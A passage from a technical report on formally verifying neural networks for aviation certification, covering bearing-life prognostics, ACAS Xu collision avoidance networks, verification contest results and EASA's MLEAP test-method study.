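Stability and robustness have the same formula. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) uses "stability" for changes around the training data and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). EASA instead distinguishes the two by whether conditions are ordinary or adverse. Under either definition, the engineer's choice of x, δ and ε determines which property a proof supports, so a certifier would need to see the reasons for that choice as well as the proof.

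Monotonicity means that more wear must not lengthen the predicted life. If W is the set of readings that rise as the bearing wears, then:

    x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for each i in W, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all other i  ⇒  f(x′) ≤ f(x)

Stability does not guarantee this. A network whose prediction rises by one hour whenever vibration increases could easily pass the stability check with ε at 20 hours, even though its prediction should fall.

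A network that always predicts 400 hours would be both stable and monotonic. The released properties therefore include a third type, which Collins calls "if-then". If the readings lie in certain ranges, the prediction must lie in an expected range:

    a ≤ x ≤ b  ⇒  l ≤ f(x) ≤ u

Suppose one such property requires a prediction of more than 600 hours for a nearly new bearing, and another requires a prediction of less than 100 hours for a badly worn one. The constant network must fail at least one of them.

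### Proofs around recorded points

Ideally, stability and monotonicity would hold for every x in the operational design domain. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each of these global properties with a set of local ones, each around one point in the test data. They then checked the local properties in two steps. The first, abstract interpretation, calculates a range for the output, like the interval bounds in the small example. If that range is too wide to prove the property, the second runs the network on many changed inputs to search for a counterexample. A case stays undecided if neither step succeeds.

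Fixing one of the two points makes monotonicity much easier to check, because f(x) becomes a known number and the tool has to analyse the network only once. But it also weakens the property. Suppose the network predicts a life of 500 hours at the recorded level of vibration, 480 hours when vibration is 10% higher, and 490 hours when it is 20% higher. The local property can hold because the last two predictions are both below 500, even though predicted life increases by ten hours as vibration rises from 10% to 20% above the recorded level.

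A local proof also covers very little of the input space. If 16 of 400 readings can change, the other 384 must stay exactly as recorded. A faulty sensor would probably distort all of its readings in the window, and if the window has more than 16 time steps, none of the released stability properties allows that many changes. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge the gap between local and global properties, and leave it to future work to gather evidence that the reduction is sound in practice and to calculate how much it misses.

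### What other tools found

*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) provides the trained networks, the test data and the procedure for generating properties so that other researchers can try their own tools. The bearing networks have been part of the VNN-COMP contest since 2022. The contest gives a tool 10 points for each correct answer and none for no answer, and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 cases in the bearing benchmark, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. They were also fast. PyRAT, a French tool that came third overall, needed at most 1.34 seconds for each of the last 23 cases. This suggests that exponential growth in run time hardly matters for networks and disturbances of this size.

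One of those 23 cases was much harder for some tools. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, took 20.1 seconds to prove it, compared with 0.41 seconds for each of the others it proved. A third tool, SobolBox, took 994 seconds.

Together, CORA and SobolBox would have proved or disproved every property, which illustrates why Collins combined two steps. CORA calculates ranges of possible outputs. It proved all 45 true properties but found none of the 17 counterexamples. SobolBox samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. It found all 17 counterexamples but reported only one property as proved, and its developer warns that such reports are unsound because the search may have missed a counterexample.

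The 17 counterexamples do not necessarily mean the network is bad. Collins generates many of the properties around randomly chosen test points, and a prediction could reasonably move a lot when 16 readings change by 40%. But a certifier would want an explanation for each one. The engineer might show that the disturbance cannot occur, retrain the network, or accept a wider limit ε, although under the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, ε would have been fixed before the test.

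Training does not guarantee monotonicity. The 2026 contest included 50 monotonicity questions about networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Designers can instead build monotonicity into the model. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* describes an engine-life predictor that is monotonic by construction, provided that it calculates damage as a running total of non-negative steps, which can never fall. The paper makes no certification claim, and nobody has yet run a proof tool on the model.

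### Which of EASA's objectives the proofs support

EASA stated that ForMuLA addressed the Concept Paper's objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11) and of the trained model (LM-12). EASA's summary of the project also lists robustness (LM-13) and compliance with intended behaviour. The proofs fit some of these objectives much better than others.

| What EASA asks for | What local proofs on the bearing network contribute |
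|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11) | Little, since a proof about one network does not show how another training run would turn out |
| Stability of the trained model (LM-12) | Certainty around the recorded points, but EASA asks for the whole ODD |
| Robustness of the trained model (LM-13) | Certainty for adverse conditions that someone has written as a formula |
| Generalisation bounds (LM-04) | None directly, since a stable prediction can still be wrong |
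| Stability and robustness of the converted model (IMP-09, IMP-10) | Evidence only if engineers repeat the proof on the converted network or show that conversion preserves the property |

ForMuLA also examined the quality of the data, for which Collins used statistical methods.

EASA concluded that formal methods can be used to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to be more scalable and widely applicable. The agency did not recommend a particular tool, and passed the results to its larger MLEAP project. ForMuLA therefore made formal proof a plausible means of compliance, but did not establish how many local proofs would be enough.

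Collins had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Cofer's presentation of the project lists, as one of its goals, having formal methods proposed as a means of compliance, "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area". This interest does not make the proofs less valid, and anyone can repeat the checks because the networks are public. But Collins chose the example and the properties, so its interest is a reason to look carefully at those choices.

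### From single points to a whole domain

To cover the whole operational design domain, a verifier needs a mathematical description of it. The simplest description gives each input a minimum and a maximum, but the resulting box usually contains combinations of values that never occur. For example, if a bearing always runs hot when it vibrates strongly, the box still includes strong vibration at a low temperature. The verifier may report a counterexample there, and engineers would spend time on a failure that cannot happen.

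A convex hull excludes many of these combinations. It is the smallest convex region that contains all the recorded points, and it consists of all their weighted averages:

    x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ = 1

These conditions are linear, which suits proof tools. The first version of the contest's shared file format could not express constraints like these, and its developers set out to fix this in the second version, released in 2026.

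The hull can include impossible points between two groups of recordings, such as averages of readings taken on the ground and at cruising altitude. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a worse problem is that the hull leaves out realistic points. If the inputs vary fairly independently, a new recording will almost always fall outside the hull of the old ones unless the collection is enormous, so a proof for the entire hull would guarantee almost nothing about the next flight.

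Collins has also worked on proving how large a network's error can be on inputs it was not trained on. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method that gives a mathematical guarantee, whereas the usual statistical bounds hold only with a certain confidence.

One way to prove such a limit is to divide the input space into small regions. Suppose a network imitates a known function of one input. In one region, a verifier shows that the network's output lies between 41.2 and 41.9, and engineers know that the correct value lies between 41.0 and 41.6. The error there is at most 41.9 − 41.0 = 0.9. Repeating this for every region gives a proven limit for the whole domain.

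With 100 intervals per input, two inputs give 10,000 regions and five give 10 billion. Clever splitting can greatly reduce these numbers, but no scheme of this kind could cover 400 inputs that vary freely. The calculation also requires knowing the range of correct values in every region. Engineers know this range for the cruising-altitude function that Collins took to the FAA, but not for bearings, because a recording shows only how long one bearing lasted.

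### Networks that replace physical models

Aircraft manufacturers also train networks, called surrogate models, to replace slow physical simulations, such as those that calculate the stress in a part from the loads on it. Like the bearing network, these models estimate quantities, whereas most verification research concerns classifiers.

At Airbus, Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, defines local stability for surrogates with many outputs. Around an input X, she considers every input Z that differs from X by at most 5%. Each output i has a lower limit lᵢ(X) and an upper limit uᵢ(X). The property holds if the largest violation is no greater than zero:

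    g(Z; X) = maxᵢ max( fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z) )
    max g(Z; X) over all permitted Z ≤ 0

Suppose the network predicts stress at two places on a part, with permitted ranges of 190 to 210 and 330 to 370. If some permitted change in the loads gives 207 and 372, the first output is within its range but the second is 2 above its limit, so g is 2 and the property fails. Because g combines all the outputs in a single number, an output within its range cannot offset one outside its range.

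Ducoffe also lists partial monotonicity as a requirement, which means the output should rise or fall steadily with some of the inputs, but not necessarily all. Surrogates suit such checks better than the bearing network does, because engineers can rerun the simulation whenever they are unsure of the right answer. If they centre the permitted range on the simulated value instead of the network's prediction, a proof of stability also bounds the network's error near X.

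### Does success with bearings carry over to cameras?

Cofer defends starting with easy cases. In 2023 he proposed two starting points for machine learning on aircraft. One was functions of low criticality, which could be tested mainly as a "black box". The other was simple networks that take a few well-defined sensor readings as input. For these, formal proof or very dense testing might rule out unintended behaviour even at the highest assurance level. He excluded images from the second group and said that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives.

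The bearing network is of low criticality, but with at least 400 inputs it is hardly simple. Success with it therefore shows that proof tools can go some way beyond Cofer's second group. The 2026 results of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the contest, give an idea of how far:

| Network | Inputs | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
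| Bearing life | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| A second Collins network | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The proportions for photographs are not typical, because the contest's participants removed images for which a simple method could find a proof. They also removed most of the images with known counterexamples from the transformer set. Still, undecided cases appear only among the photographs. The transformers are far smaller than those in commercial use, and each pixel could change by only 1 on a scale of 255.

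Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 transformer cases. It may be better at this type of network, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest, and the contest penalises a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A certifier would need to check ACT's 77 additional proofs independently before relying on them.

The tools are improving quickly, though. α,β-CROWN solved about 94% of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92% with no recorded errors. Its two developers created it in two months, mostly by having an AI system write the code. For a simplified object detector that works on 52-by-52-pixel images, Vibecheck proved 64 of 72 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 66.

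A harder problem with cameras is deciding what to prove. A vibration reading has a physical meaning, a plausible range and an expected effect on the bearing's life. Of these, a single pixel has only a range. No law of physics requires a detector to become more or less certain of an aircraft when one pixel gets brighter, so there is no obvious equivalent of the monotonicity property. Cofer also gives both size and requirements as reasons why perception is the hardest function to verify, and faster tools help only with size.

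One promising approach is to describe the scene with a few numbers and use a second network to turn them into an image. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University contributed an example in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The combined network has four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the error in heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Engineers can state sensible requirements for the first two. In the contest's 60 cases, tools had to determine whether the steering output stays close to a simpler model. Nine tools solved all 60, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

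These proofs cover only images that the second network can generate. If it never generates wet tarmac or a line half hidden by tyre marks, none of the 59 proofs covers real photographs that show them.

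## Formal proof on a collision avoidance network for drones

The ACAS Xu system keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Attempts to verify its neural networks prompted much of the research behind today's proof tools. Like the network that steers a taxiing aircraft, these networks depend on only a few numbers. But here the numbers directly describe the encounter with the other aircraft, so the proof does not rely on generated images.

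### A lookup table and 45 networks

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots when other aircraft come too close. ACAS X is its next generation, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The standards bodies RTCA (2021) and EUROCAE prepared the technical standard for ACAS Xu together.

Engineers worked out the best response to each situation in advance and stored the results in a large table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, list seven quantities that describe a situation:

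- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the drone and the intruder, in feet per second
- τ, the time in seconds until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The table scores each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The advisory with the lowest score is the best, and the drone chooses again every second.

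The table takes up more than 2 GB according to Katz and colleagues, and 4 GB according to Pagetti (2023). Both sizes are large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table. They trained 45, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as input, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and outputs five scores. Each has 13,305 parameters, for a total of about 600,000. At four bytes per parameter, the networks take up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

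Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because they also produce scores for all the situations between the tested ones.

### One property that holds and one that fails

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Two of them are:

Property 3
    If    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,
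          v_own ≥ 980  and  v_int ≥ 960,
    then  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Property 8
    If    0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760,  −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π,  −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1,
          600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200  and  600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200,
    then  "clear of conflict" or "weak left" has the lowest score.

Property 3 applies to 42 of the networks and describes an intruder almost straight ahead, flying towards the drone. Property 8 applies only to the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost. It describes an intruder behind the drone and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction. There is no urgency, so the drone should either finish its gentle turn or stop turning.

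A solver checks a property by searching for an input that violates it. For Property 3, it searches the stated ranges for a point where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The property is false if the solver finds such a point and proved if the solver shows that none exists.

A network from Muraro (2025), in *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a master's thesis at the University of Padua, is small enough to show both outcomes:

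    y = 2 − max(0, 2x + 8) + 5·max(0, −3x − 7)

Suppose the required property is that y is never positive when x is zero or less. The solver can try the case where both units are active, which means x is between −4 and −7/3. The formula then simplifies to y = −41 − 17x, and x = −3 gives y = 10, which refutes the property.

If the property only has to hold for x between −2 and 0, then 2x + 8 lies between 4 and 8, so the first unit is always active. Similarly, −3x − 7 lies between −7 and −1, so the second unit is always zero. This leaves y = −6 − 2x, which is at most −2, and the solver has proved the property without checking separate cases.

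Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, can prove properties of networks with 300 ReLU units. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as two variables and lets them violate the ReLU relation at first, then repairs the violations one by one. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about 10% of the units, the tighter bounds often determined whether the rest were active or inactive, so it avoided checking most of the 2^300 possible cases.

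### The results of 2017 and the speed of later tools

| Property | Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
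| 4 | Slower aircraft ahead, flying away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
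| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

This was a large advance at the time, because earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. On eight much simpler questions about the ACAS Xu networks, the best general-purpose solver answered three within four hours, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

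Katz and colleagues judged the 35 counterexamples to Property 2 acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to Property 8, however, was a real error. The network's output differed from the table's, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it.

Later tools are much faster than Reluplex. On these networks, one exact method running on several processor cores was on average about 19 times as fast, and an approximate version was 118 times as fast. In the 2026 VNN-COMP contest, the winning tool answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions.

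Reluplex could establish stability across the whole input space only for small networks. Katz and colleagues' formula for this property, which compares any two nearby inputs, is essentially the same as EASA's. To check it, a solver has to analyse two copies of the network at once, with no small region to limit the search. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues instead proved local robustness around five chosen points. The distance over which the advisory stayed the same varied from point to point, so they concluded that engineers would have to set each acceptable limit individually.

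### Proven properties and possible collisions

Proving a property can provide little evidence of safety. In Property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The proof shows that the network detects the danger, but the drone would have needed to turn much earlier.

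Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, therefore studied the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They divided the possible situations into a finite number of cells and tried to prove that no sequence of advisories leads to a collision. Where the proof failed, they made the cells finer until they found encounters in which the original system allows a collision. Whether the aircraft can reach a collision is a reachability question in the sense of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, and none of the ten properties covers it. The result concerns the early prototype that most verification researchers use and does not show that the standardised table has the same fault.

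### Why this case suits proof

The collision avoidance network has only five inputs, so engineers can divide its whole input space into regions and examine each one. The developers of the bearing network could prove properties only around recorded points, because that network has at least 400 inputs.

The table also supplies a nearly complete specification. It gives the correct advisory for every situation it lists, so a developer can check the network against every entry. This removes much of the usual worry about generalisation. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, trained and evaluated their networks on the entire table. They encouraged overfitting, which developers normally try to avoid, because the network only has to reproduce the table.

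Like the Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude, the network replaces an existing solution, which can serve as a reference. Most learned systems have no such reference. For example, no table lists the right answer for every chest X-ray, and companies use machine learning for such tasks largely because nobody can write one.

Damour and colleagues, who include engineers from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, also think that the ten properties are not enough for certification. The properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard. The table is part of that standard, so the team proposed to prove that the network agrees with the table.

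### A network with the table as a backup

Their design uses the network where they can prove agreement and keeps the original table for the remaining situations. They build it as follows:

1. Train a network to reproduce the table's scores.
2. Divide the input space into boxes, with the table's own grid values as edges.
3. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
4. Prove that, everywhere in the box, the network can only give an advisory on that list.
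5. Where the proof fails, store the box and the matching part of the table on the aircraft.
6. In flight, check which box the drone is in, and use the table if it is a stored one and the network otherwise.

The condition in step 4 is:

    decisions_network(box) ⊆ decisions_table(box)

If the table gives "strong left" at every corner of a box, the network must give "strong left" throughout the box to pass. If some corners have "weak left" instead, the network may give either advisory. The table gives a single advisory in 87% of the boxes, so the condition usually allows only one.

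Damour and colleagues simplified the problem by fixing the drone's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and by assuming that the aircraft had already lost vertical separation. They describe these speeds as the worst case most of the time. This reduced the problem to 304,000 boxes. They first ran a quick incomplete tool, which took about 15 minutes per design. They then ran slower complete tools on the boxes it left undecided, and these took 48 to 63 hours.

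Each stored box needs 24 bytes for its corners. The networks of the original design needed 974 kB of stored boxes, which corresponds to about 40,600 boxes, so the proof covered some 87% of the space. A newly trained set with the same layer sizes needed only 4.1 kB, or about 170 boxes, so the proof covered more than 99.9%. The difference shows how much training can matter, although the older networks may have done worse partly because they imitate an early version of the table. By the parameter count above, the five networks needed for this simplified problem take about 270 kB, so the backup adds very little. (Damour and colleagues put the original 45 networks at 150 MB, which does not fit their layer sizes.)

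This design handles incomplete proof well. A certifier of an ordinary network has to decide how to treat an undecided case, but here an undecided box takes a few bytes of memory and does not reduce safety. Developers could skip the slow tools and use the table for every undecided box, which would take more memory but less computing time. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup plans as a way to make systems robust, and this design also specifies exactly when the backup must take over.

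The switch between network and table then becomes safety-critical, but it is ordinary software that developers can check under DO-178C. A German Aerospace Center project page, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists requirements for such systems, including that each permitted input must have at least one network or table that covers it, since a gap would leave the drone without an advisory.

Extending the proof to all speeds would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million. At the same rate, the slow tools would need eight to ten months, although developers could shorten this with faster tools or by running many proofs in parallel. They would also have to repeat the work for other values of τ.

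The design also inherits any mistakes in the table. Damour and colleagues presented their evidence as a 120-element assurance case, a structured argument much like a safety case. In it, they acknowledged that agreement with a standardised table may not be enough, and they responded with simulations that compare the two designs in operation. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, applied similar arguments to ACAS Xu in preparation for ED-324. They warned that parts might have to change with the final standard.

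Muraro tried to remove the failures by retraining instead. When a solver finds a counterexample, his program keeps the input, changes the output by the smallest amount that satisfies the property, and adds the corrected example to the training data. For example, if a score of −5 should be at least 0, the program changes it to 0. It then retrains the network and repeats the proof. This method needs no table on board, but each round of retraining may leave another counterexample. It also guarantees only the properties that someone specified. The hybrid design is safer if a trusted backup exists, but retraining is more useful for systems without one, as with most cameras.

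### Defining the conditions of use

The usefulness of a proof over the whole input space depends on how well that space is defined. EASA requires an operational design domain (ODD) for the machine learning component and a broader operational domain for the whole system, but it does not prescribe a method for defining either. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe a method they developed at the German Aerospace Center and tried on PYCASX, a research system modelled on both ACAS Xu and its counterpart for piloted aircraft.

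The method starts with a description of how people will use the system and turns it into a table of conditions, each marked as included or excluded. The developers then work out what each condition means for the network. For example, PYCASX as a whole operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet. The network for vertical manoeuvres responds only to the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so its ODD covers differences of up to 10,000 feet in either direction. This is the most that two aircraft can close in 60 seconds if one climbs and the other descends, each at 5,000 feet per minute.

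The paper counts 16 attributes in the ODD for horizontal manoeuvres, compared with six in the one that EASA's MLEAP project wrote for ACAS Xu. The six are ranges for the network's inputs and τ. The additions include the type of aircraft and the drone's ability to turn at 3 degrees per second. Turning ability matters because a correct advisory of "strong left" does not help a drone that can turn at only 2 degrees per second. No proof about the network could reveal this problem, since turning ability is not one of the network's inputs.

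The ODD also makes explicit the optimistic assumptions that the pilot's reaction time is zero and that GPS positions are exact. A certifier would probably question the zero reaction time, because an aircraft at the maximum speed of 600 knots travels about 5,000 feet in five seconds.

Werner and colleagues fully met eight of the 11 requirements they took from EASA's guidance and partly met the other three. They criticise the MLEAP version for not stating how values are distributed within each range, which EASA requires, but they left most of these entries blank too, to be filled in once developers have collected the data. Their format also cannot express conditions that link several attributes, such as a speed range that depends on the flight rules. The resulting ODD can therefore include combinations that never occur, as a simple box of ranges would for the bearing network.

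### From the proved network to the installed one

Rounding errors can make an installed network differ from the proved one, and they can also occur in the solver. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness, so even their results on the mathematical networks were not proofs in the strictest sense.

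Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit such rounding errors. They attacked image classifiers that a complete verifier had declared robust around particular pictures. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just prove the network robust around it, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer. Next they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors made the network give a wrong answer. They found such pictures for several ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics chips, though each needed a separate search because its rounding errors were different.

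This attacker chooses only the input. An attacker who also designs the network can do more, as Jia and Rinard showed with an incomplete verifier and Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 with their machine-detecting networks.

If the developer is honest, the 2025 attack is largely ruled out, but the attack that needs only a chosen input with nearly tied scores is still possible. Damour and colleagues found that the table's scores are closest together at very short range. A tie there may do little harm if the two turns really are about equally good, but a certifier would still want evidence that rounding cannot produce a clearly wrong advisory.

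One way to show that the installed network satisfies the property is to prove it with a margin. Suppose a solver shows that in every head-on encounter some other advisory beats "clear of conflict" by at least 0.01. If engineers can also prove that rounding never shifts a score by more than 0.001, the gap can shrink by at most 0.002, and the installed network satisfies the property too. Rounding errors in the solver's own calculations must also be bounded. Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting a verifier's settings without such a bound does not solve the problem. They recommend that verifiers model the rounding of the installed program, or that developers use quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

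ACAS Xu allows a simpler solution because it has so few inputs. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes rounding each input to a fixed grid before it enters the network. The network can then receive only a finite number of input combinations, and developers can run it on all of them. With 100 steps for each of the five inputs, there are 10 billion combinations. At a million runs per second, checking one network would take less than three hours. If developers run the installed program on the same type of computer as the aircraft uses, the check also covers rounding errors in the network's calculations. The traffic sign classifier has 12,288 inputs, which is too many for this method.

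Developers who can't check every input need to know exactly what the installed program calculates. Software for graphics chips often splits a sum across many processors, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extends an existing format for describing networks so that developers can trace such changes back to the trained model, and demonstrates the extended format on an embedded graphics computer. EASA asks for this kind of evidence in IMP-06, its objective on conversion.

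## A comparison of test methods commissioned by the aviation regulator

ACAS Xu comes with a table of correct answers, but few other learned systems do. EASA also needed test methods for systems that process speech and photographs, so it commissioned a research project called MLEAP, short for Machine Learning Application Approval. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 and received €1,457,400 from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to EASA's factsheet *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. It aimed to find concrete means of compliance with EASA's learning assurance objectives.

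### Three partners and three applications

Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary that advises on safety and risk, was the lead contractor and studied generalisation. Airbus supplied models and data from its own projects. LNE, which has evaluated more than 950 AI systems since 2008, studied data quality. Numalis, a software company in Montpellier, studied robustness.

*MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) discloses that Numalis sells a verification tool called Saimple and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Numalis compared statistical, formal and empirical methods, so it had a product in one of the three families it was assessing. The consortium reported many failed proofs, which suggests the comparison was not meant to promote the tool, but its measurements deserve more trust than its ratings. EASA published the results without adopting the consortium's opinions.

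The full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes three applications. One turns air traffic controllers' speech into text. Airbus wanted a word error rate of at most 10%, whatever the accent or background noise. This rate is the number of words the system replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

Airbus's model came close on the company's own test recordings, with an error rate of 11.43%. On ATCO2, a public collection of about an hour of speech with Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian accents, its error rate was 91.05%. The consortium blames unfamiliar accents, recording equipment and place names, but did not test these causes separately. Two much larger public models, further trained on Airbus's recordings, had error rates of about 15% on Airbus's test set and 29% on ATCO2. Nobody had checked whether they were fast enough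 for live use. Still, a certifier who saw only the results on Airbus's test set would have preferred Airbus's model, which failed almost completely on ATCO2.

Another application looks for dents and lightning strikes in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. For training, Airbus provided 3,659 photographs containing 1,225 dents, but only 28 photographs of lightning damage. The detector reached an average precision of 61.91% for dents and 41% for lightning. Average precision combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of damage found. The lightning figure comes from a test on just 11 strikes, so it could easily have been much higher or lower.

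The networks for ACAS Xu, the third application, should always give the same advisory as the standard's table. They usually do, but for some distant intruders on the right, one network gives a sharp turn where the table gives a gentle one.

### Whether the data resemble the real world

LNE checked whether data sets were complete and representative. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the operational design domain (ODD), and representative if its key characteristics are distributed as they are in real use. The two properties can conflict. If one inspection photograph in a thousand shows a lightning strike, a representative set of 10,000 contains about ten strikes, which is too few to learn from. Developers have to add more photographs of strikes, so the set is no longer representative.

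The consortium identified more than 15 factors that influence these properties, including the number of input dimensions, the quality of the labels and the balance between classes. It reviewed more than 80 publications and selected about 20 methods for testing. Galibert and colleagues conclude that "no tested solution isolates even a subset" of the factors. An engineer who gets a poor score therefore can't tell whether the data lack some lighting condition, contain wrong labels or include a class that is hard to recognise.

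Data augmentation illustrates the problem. Developers enlarge a data set by adding rotated, blurred or brightened copies of its images, and LNE tried several tools to see whether this had improved the aircraft photographs. The results, which EASA (2024) presented at a conference in July 2024, did not agree:

- Principal component analysis, which reduces each image to a few numbers that people can plot, showed denser but narrower coverage. LNE read this as better completeness and worse representativeness.
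- Entropy, a measure of how varied the image content is, rose far too much for one type of damage, reasonably for another and hardly at all for the third.
- Neuron coverage, which records the parts of the network that the images activate, showed no difference in trend.

The detector's average precision fell from 54.5% to 39.9% when the consortium retrained it on augmented lightning photographs. The test contained only 13 strikes, but it provides no evidence that augmentation helped.

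Some tools found specific faults. Cleanlab, an open-source program, flagged 284 of the 3,659 dent photographs as blurry and 143 as near duplicates. Such checks save people time but don't reveal which conditions are missing from the photographs. The detector has to work indoors and outdoors, but Airbus had not labelled the photographs as one or the other, so nobody could easily count each kind. LNE found the damage photographs reasonably balanced, though too few. However, the consortium noticed elsewhere that the lightning photographs lacked some paint colours, camera angles and lighting conditions.

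Speech was even harder. LNE wanted to group recordings by meaning to see which kinds of instruction were missing. It tried four ways of turning speech into numbers, but none captured meaning.

A more promising method lists every combination of conditions that the data do not cover, such as a dent on a dark surface in evening light. It works best with a small number of labelled conditions, and LNE tried it mostly on simple practice data. To use it, an applicant would have to record those conditions when taking the photographs.

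### Generalisation bounds in practice

For EASA's objective LM-04, on generalisation bounds, the consortium calculated four bounds for each application, before and after training. For the speech and damage models, it had to approximate the layers with simpler ones.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dent detector | 7 million | 3,659 photographs | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
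| Speech transcriber | 310 million | Hours of recordings | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
| One ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | 13 million table entries | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

A bound on an error rate must be below 1 to be informative, since no error rate exceeds 100%. These bounds apply instead to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, which can be on another scale. The consortium nevertheless considers the values for the two large models useless as guarantees. It estimates that informative bounds would require more than a billion training examples. Bounds can be tight for moderately sized networks with plenty of data, but the choice of formula matters. On a retrained ACAS Xu network, five of nine formulas gave values above 1.

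The method's success with ACAS Xu doesn't help a certifier much, since the lookup table makes a bound almost unnecessary there. The method failed for the applications that do need a bound. Even a tight bound would not have predicted the speech model's collapse on ATCO2, which was due to distribution shift.

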